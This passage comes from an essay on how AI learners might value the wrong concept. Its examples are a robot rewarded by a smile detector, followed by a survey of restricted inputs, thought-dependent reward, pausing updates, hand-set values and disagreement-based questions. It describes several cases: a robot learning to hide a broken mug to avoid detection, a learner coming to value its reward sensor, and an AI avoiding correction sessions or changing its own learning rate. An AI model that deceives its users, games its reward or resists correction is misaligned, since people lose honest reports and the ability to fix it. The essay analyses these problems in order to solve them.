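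They first trained several models to add numbers of limited length. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got 76% of sums right within that range and none right with 21 or 22 digits. When they also gave it a signal that marked which column each digit belonged to, it got 92% right within the range, 73% just beyond it and 34% with 23 or 24 digits. The signal was an inductive bias that contained no instructions for adding, but it greatly changed how the model continued from the same kind of examples.

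In another experiment, ten models worked on 214 pairs of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write this as a formula, (a − b − c)d, and then use its own formula on a problem with the same structure about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the second problem in each pair directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%.

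With much larger numbers, the better model fell to 43.5%. It had written 191 correct formulas. Using them, it got 181 answers right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the largest, so having the right formula evidently didn't guarantee that the model could apply it.

In the last test, Qwen3-32B received a complete procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps.

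Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not fully learned to abstract rules or apply them repeatedly. That is a fair description of the scores, but we can't use them to determine whether a model means plus or quus. Most people would also fail to add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, and they would call the error a slip, not a sign that they meant another function. A perfect score wouldn't have answered Kripke either, because it would have been one more finite list of correct sums. We can use the tests to predict how far a model's successes extend and how suddenly they stop, but the percentages apply only to the models tested. The three Qwen3 models are open models from 2025, well behind the strongest systems of October 2026.

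The 24 correct sequences matter most for the robot because they show that most of the model's right answers didn't come with a correct run of the procedure. Those answers were therefore poor evidence of how the model would do on longer numbers. Similarly, a robot that has pleased Anna a hundred times may have used a method that fails when a second person moves in.

### Showing instead of telling

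Wittgenstein's remarks have also inspired proposals for building safer machines. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. A clever machine can therefore find interpretations that aren't incorrect but that its designers hate. A machine told to make people happy might paralyse their faces into smiles. Adding more rules doesn't help, because the machine can interpret those in unwanted ways too.

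Badea and Artus's best example comes from American football. Players once discovered that they could link arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charge down the field. No rule forbade this "flying wedge", and it was very effective, but it was also dangerous and dull, so the sport banned it. The values that made it objectionable, such as skill and flair, were not in the rules, and some people may not have known how much they cared about those values until the wedge threatened them. Badea and Artus want machines to acquire values of this kind through examples and moral reasoning, an approach they call "Show, not Tell".

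Examples alone can't do this, however. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* reproduces a passage in which Kripke traces the whole problem to having given himself only finitely many examples of the function he meant. The robot's hundred rewards were also examples, and if a rule is open to many interpretations, so is a set of examples.

People also have a common upbringing and a great deal of correction. Machine training can imitate some of this. Designers could show a machine how people of different backgrounds carry out the same request in many settings. They could also have these people mark the machine's own attempts as acceptable or not, keeping a record of who gave each verdict. The machine might then learn that "tidy the desk" means one thing to Anna and another to her brother. This would probably prevent many ordinary misunderstandings, but it wouldn't settle what to do in a situation that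 none of the trainers had imagined and about which they might well disagree.

People deal with unforeseen cases by arguing about them afterwards and changing the rule, which works only if they can still undo the harm or prevent the next instance. The footballers could ban the flying wedge after seeing it because there were more matches to play. Badea and Artus hold that the danger from misinterpretation grows in proportion to a machine's causal connection to the world. A chess program can do little damage by interpreting its instructions strangely, but a program that controls a hospital's drug supply can kill people before anyone can object.

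## What can fix the concept besides more reward

A program that controls a hospital's drug supply can't learn its values from accidents, and even harmless training can teach a learner to value the wrong thing. The afternoon with the spoon gave the robot more data, but also more reason to value its sensor. Besides giving more rewards, designers can choose what the value function takes as input, when it learns and what the reward depends on. They can also edit the value function directly or have the learner ask questions.

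### Restricted inputs

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweet water from a spout where every lick set off a flash and a click. They then made some of the rats ill, for instance with X-rays, and gave others an electric shock. Later they offered the rats sweet water without the flash and click, and plain water with the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but not the plain water, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

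Every rat had experienced the taste, the flash and the click together, so its history fitted both "sweet water is bad" and "bright, noisy water is bad". Which of the two it learned depended on the kind of harm that followed.

Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought it had too many treatments and others too few. In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Cues*, Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968) used food pellets that differed in size or flavour. Rats learned to avoid a flavour but not a size after illness, and a size but not a flavour after pain. Michael Domjan points out in his retrospective, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls. Later research supplied them, though mostly in Domjan's own laboratory.

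Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea gets input from taste but not from sight or hearing. If so, an animal can't learn to associate a flash with nausea, however often the flash comes first. Garcia and colleagues similarly concluded that learning depends on signals for the cue and the outcome converging somewhere in the brain. But the results would also fit a connection from sight or hearing that learns very slowly.

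Suppose the robot's designers leave the "detector" feature connected to the value function but give it a hundredth of the learning rate of the other three features. After the first hundred smiles, "detector" has about 0.3% of the credit instead of 25%. But a weight of 1 on "detector" is still the only weighting that fits every reward the robot could receive, so a long enough history will move all the value to it.

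If the designers cut the connection, "detector" can never gain value. Anna's frowns then move all the weight to "smile". When the spoon sets off the detector in the empty kitchen, the robot predicts 0 and receives 1, but none of its three remaining features is present, so no weight changes. (If the value function had a feature for bright flashes, the flash would take the credit.)

The world-model keeps forming new features, and none of them has a label. Designers would have to recognise every feature that carries information about the detector, including "smiling face turned towards me", and cut each one off from the value function. Rats avoid this problem because their restriction seems to apply to whole senses, not single concepts. Designers could likewise withhold the clock, which would stop the robot from valuing things differently in June. They could also withhold features that distinguish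 one person from another, so that the robot couldn't value only Anna. They can't withhold Anna's undetached parts, because any input that responds to her responds to them. A value function with fewer inputs also predicts reward less accurately, although Byrnes doubts that the most accurate predictor is always best for the learner as a whole.

### A detector of other people

Restricting a learner's inputs keeps it from valuing certain concepts, but evolution also had to make people value a particular one, since they care about each other. This is hard to explain on Byrnes's theory, because the hardwired parts of the brain contain no concept of a person and the learned parts contain only unlabelled patterns. He sketches a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

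People are born with crude circuits that respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. These circuits pick up simple patterns of shape and movement, so they miss some people and respond to some things that aren't people. When one of them responds, it switches on a signal, here called the person signal, elsewhere in the hardwired part of the brain. A separate predictor takes the world-model's concepts as input and learns to predict the person signal. Once it has learned, it can switch the signal on without the inborn circuits responding. That is why hearing that a friend is in hospital can affect someone alone in a room.

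*Reward Function Design* explains the need for that last step with a spider. Hardwired circuits can respond to the sight of a spider, but not to the news that one is behind the sofa. If the learner got a bad signal only when the spider was in view, it would soon discover that closing its eyes stopped the signal.

The predictor would gradually stop responding to thoughts of absent people if it learned from every absence. Suppose the robot's predictor has a weight of 1 on "Anna" and a learning rate of 0.1. The robot thinks about Anna twenty times while she is on holiday, and each time the hardwired circuits detect no face. If the predictor learns each time, the weight falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Byrnes proposes that the brain sets the learning rate to zero at such moments, so the weight would stay at 1 and the predictor would keep responding to thoughts of her.

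*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the predictor as learning only when the circuits respond to a person. Taken literally, that can't be right, because the predictor would get only positive examples and could fit them all by responding to everything. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives a better version, in which the predictor learns whenever the learner is paying attention to what is in front of them, so kettles and chairs can provide the negative examples.

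The drawback is that a predictor that ignores some evidence can keep its mistakes. If just the idea of a spider alarms someone, thousands of harmless garden spiders may not change that, because each alarm counts as evidence that the alarm was right.

Byrnes is very confident about the innate circuits and the learned predictors, fairly confident about the control of learning rates, and much less confident about the particular social instincts he builds from them. He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the person signal might be. To look for it, he suggests finding the face-detecting cells and then studying whatever they send signals to.

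With a detector like this, the robot wouldn't have to extrapolate from Anna to the plumber, because his face would switch on the person signal the first time he walked in, provided he took off his dust mask. But the talking doll's face would switch it on too. The setup also doesn't distinguish a concept that will change in June from one that won't.

### Reward that depends on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on what the learner does and on the state of the world outside it. The smile detector's reward is behaviourist, as are almost all the reward functions in the research literature. He argues that all such rewards are flawed because punishing a learner for lying looks exactly like punishing it for getting caught.

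Suppose the robot breaks Anna's favourite mug. If it tells her, she is upset and it loses 0.5 reward. If it hides the pieces, it loses 1 when she finds them, which happens one time in five, so its average loss is 0.2. Training therefore teaches it to hide them. Now suppose the designers add a penalty of 0.4 whenever the robot has a thought that includes misleading Anna. The average loss from hiding rises to 0.6, so the robot tells her, as it would with any penalty above 0.3.

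Byrnes thinks human compassion works in roughly this way. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens, too far away ever to affect him, and in return get his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself as immediately unpleasant as stubbing a toe. An AI trained on a behaviourist reward would lose nothing by pressing it.

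To punish a thought, fixed rules have to recognise it among the learner's unlabelled patterns. Byrnes suggests a way to do this for thoughts about other people's feelings. When a person attends to somebody else, their brain briefly stops attending to signals from its own body, so any concept of a feeling that is active at that moment is probably about the other person. A predictor that has learned from the person's own pleasure responds to the concept. A hardwired circuit combines this response with a signal that the person is attending to somebody else, and produces a reward when the other person seems pleased, whether or not they smile. This works only for feelings, because the hardwired part has signals for pleasure and tension but none for things like looking at a saxophone.

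That comes much closer to what the robot's designers wanted than a smile detector does. Still, the reward arrives when Anna *seems* pleased to the robot, so it now depends directly on the robot's own belief. The robot could get more reward by assuming that she was pleased without checking, or avoid the penalty for the mug by thinking about something else, as people do. The predictor that recognises the thought also learned from a finite history, and more than one concept fits that history.

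Byrnes holds that if we use reinforcement learning at all, we need rewards that depend on what the learner is thinking, but that such rewards are not sufficient. A reward for curiosity, for example, depends on the learner's thoughts, and he thinks it makes matters worse. His argument that such rewards are necessary assumes that a capable learner will eventually find misbehaviour that no outside observer can detect. That seems likely for a very capable learner and less likely for a household robot.

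Thought-dependent reward can also act on a bent concept before the bend. If the robot thinks in May about hiding Anna's keys in June, the thought of her being upset lowers its reward in May. This works only if the robot thinks that far ahead.

### Stopping the updates

Training keeps pulling the value function towards whatever the reward depends on. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a trade-off in how long to let this continue. The learner comes to exploit flaws in the reward if the updates go on, but if they stop, its values depend on what it happened to learn first. The first outcome is at least easier to study in advance, because designers can read the reward function and ask which strategies would score well.

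Suppose two robots start with the hundred smiles and then have the same experiences in a different order, and the designers switch off value updates halfway through. The first robot meets Anna's frowns before updates stop and the plumber's smiles afterwards. Its weights for "Anna", "human", "smile" and "detector" end at (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The second meets the plumber first and ends at (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first robot gives a frowning Anna a score of 0, and the second gives her 1/3. If they had kept learning, both would have reached (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

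There may also be no good moment to stop updating the robot's values. A feature for Anna being pleased would at best share the credit equally with the others, until the first polite smiles reduced its share. Byrnes therefore thinks stopping early is too crude, and prefers limits that apply only in certain situations, as with the predictor that doesn't learn from absence. For instance, the designers could pause value updates whenever the house is empty, so the robot would learn nothing from the spoon.

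While updates are paused, the learner can still learn how the world works and plan accordingly, though it may form useful habits more slowly.

A learner that understands its own training might also limit its own updates, much as people refuse addictive drugs. A robot that values Anna could keep the spoons out of the sun, and one that values smiles could avoid the sessions in which its designers hope to correct it. A more capable machine might change its own learning rate. Byrnes expects any AI that cares about the distant future to do this by default, just as someone who has spent years on nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But Byrnes doesn't think it's inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they age.

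Stopping the rewards can keep a learner with a good value from drifting towards valuing the sensor, but it can't give the learner a good value. It also preserves a value that is too narrow, or one that will depart from the intended concept in June.

### Setting a value by hand

The designers could also set the concept's value directly, without using reward. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd imagines asking a learner to think about helping humans get what they want, then pressing a button that raises the value of every active concept to the maximum. Byrnes made a similar proposal in 2023, with "human flourishing" as the concept. As a safeguard, he added that no later update may weaken this desire or make another one comparably strong.

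Herd's button has the same problem as the first smile, because it gives credit to whatever is active. If the designers ask the robot to think about Anna being pleased, the active concepts might include "pleased", "Anna", "smile" and the voice giving the instruction. But the designers can compare several thoughts before they press anything. Suppose they ask for three:

| The robot thinks of | Pleased | Anna | Smile | Voice |
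|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna pleased and smiling | active | active | active | active |
| A stranger pleased, with a straight face | active | – | – | active |
| Anna miserable, smiling politely | – | active | active | active |

Only "pleased" is active in the first two thoughts and inactive in the third. The designers didn't have to make Anna miserable to find this out, and they could ask about July just as easily.

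The comparison assumes that the robot has the concept and understands the request. It also assumes that the pattern the designers find means "pleased" and not "what the designers call pleased", and ruling out the second meaning would need further thoughts. Herd acknowledges that his proposal leaves open how to find the right representation, what to ask for, and how to stop values and concepts from shifting afterwards. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his version since 2023, mainly because of concept extrapolation.

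The designers also need to know which part of the learner its behaviour depends on. In CoinRun, the critic scored the wall highly while the actor tended to move right, so raising the critic's score for coins might have changed little, at least without further training. A commenter on Herd's essay similarly argues that much of what a person values is in the actor, giving the example that heroin would excite their reward system but they don't want it. Herd agrees that the actor controls a lot of behaviour, but replies that the critic trained the actor, and that the critic directly controls behaviour when people plan by imagining outcomes. His reply holds for a learner that plans the way the robot does, but a language model may have no separate critic to edit.

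### Asking where the candidates disagree

All these methods require the designers to work out which rival concepts to worry about. A learner could help by keeping several concepts that fit its history, finding a case where they differ, and asking a person about that case.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) applies this principle to image classification with a method called DivDis. In the paper's example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could label them all correctly by looking only at the background. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, or heads. Each head must label the training pictures correctly, but the heads must disagree on a second, unlabelled set. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled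 picture of a cow in a desert would be enough to choose between a head that detects cows and one that detects grass.

Making the heads give opposite answers wouldn't work, because two heads can do that while looking at the same feature. Instead, the method reduces the mutual information between their answers a and b:

I = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

This is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's.

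In one test, the training pictures showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. DivDis got 82.4% right on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. With four labels from the new pictures, it did better than two other methods did with 128. It did less well on photographs of celebrities, getting 55% right in the worst group. A rival method reached 81% there, but only after the researchers had tuned it using group labels.

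*Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to how the unlabelled pictures are distributed. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) criticise the approach in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* for requiring a lot of computation.

Independence is also an odd requirement for some rival concepts. Two independent heads that each output yes half the time agree on only half the pictures, whereas "pleased" and "smiling" might agree on nine in ten. The method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that differ on only some of the unlabelled inputs, which seems better suited to such pairs.

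The robot could use the same idea with its four candidates, "Anna", "human", "smile" and "detector". It first looks for a situation that divides them evenly, and finds Anna frowning, which is good under "Anna" and "human" but not under "smile" or "detector". The designers tell it that this isn't good, which leaves "smile" and "detector". These differ when Anna smiles with her back to the camera. The designers say that this is good, so the robot keeps "smile". It needed only two answers to choose between candidates that a hundred rewards had not separated. The second answer contradicted the detector, which no reward from the detector could have done. The designers would then have to stop using the detector to train the value function, or further training would undo the result.

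But the designers wanted Anna to be pleased, and the robot never asked about a polite smile. A polite smile in front of the camera is good under all four candidate concepts, so the robot found no disagreement between them to ask about. A learner can use an answer only to choose among concepts it has represented, and the robot hadn't represented Anna being pleased.

One remedy is for the robot to ask about some situations at random. Lee and colleagues found random questions less efficient, since many concern cases on which every head agrees, but those cases can expose a missing concept. If one smile in ten is merely polite, twenty random questions about smiles have an 88% chance of including at least one polite smile. When the designers answer that the polite smile isn't good, they contradict all four candidates, and the robot learns it needs another concept. This assumes the designers can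 tell a polite smile from a real one. They may do better if they ask Anna, and other people can correct their mistakes.

The robot can also ask about cases that no reward could cover in time. If "smown" is a candidate, it can ask in May whether a frown in July would be good. It can ask about the nursery and the rugby players to find out how to count people. No question could distinguish Anna from her undetached parts, because they don't differ in any situation.

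| Mechanism | Concepts that always occur together | Links in one causal chain | Narrower and wider concepts | Concepts that diverge after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted inputs | No | Yes, if the designers cut off every feature that reveals the sensor | Can exclude "Anna" by withholding features of individuals | Yes, if no input reveals the date |
| Detector of other people | No | Partly: protects the concept of an absent person, but a doll can set it off | Favours people in general | No |
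| Thought-dependent reward | No | Partly: separates lying from getting caught, but the learner's own belief becomes the nearest link | No | Only if the learner thinks ahead |
| Limited updates | No | Can halt the drift towards the sensor | No | No |
| Directly set value | No | Yes, if the designers find the right concept | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Questions about disagreement | No, except for ways of counting | Yes, among concepts the learner has represented | Yes, with the same limit | Yes, with the same limit |
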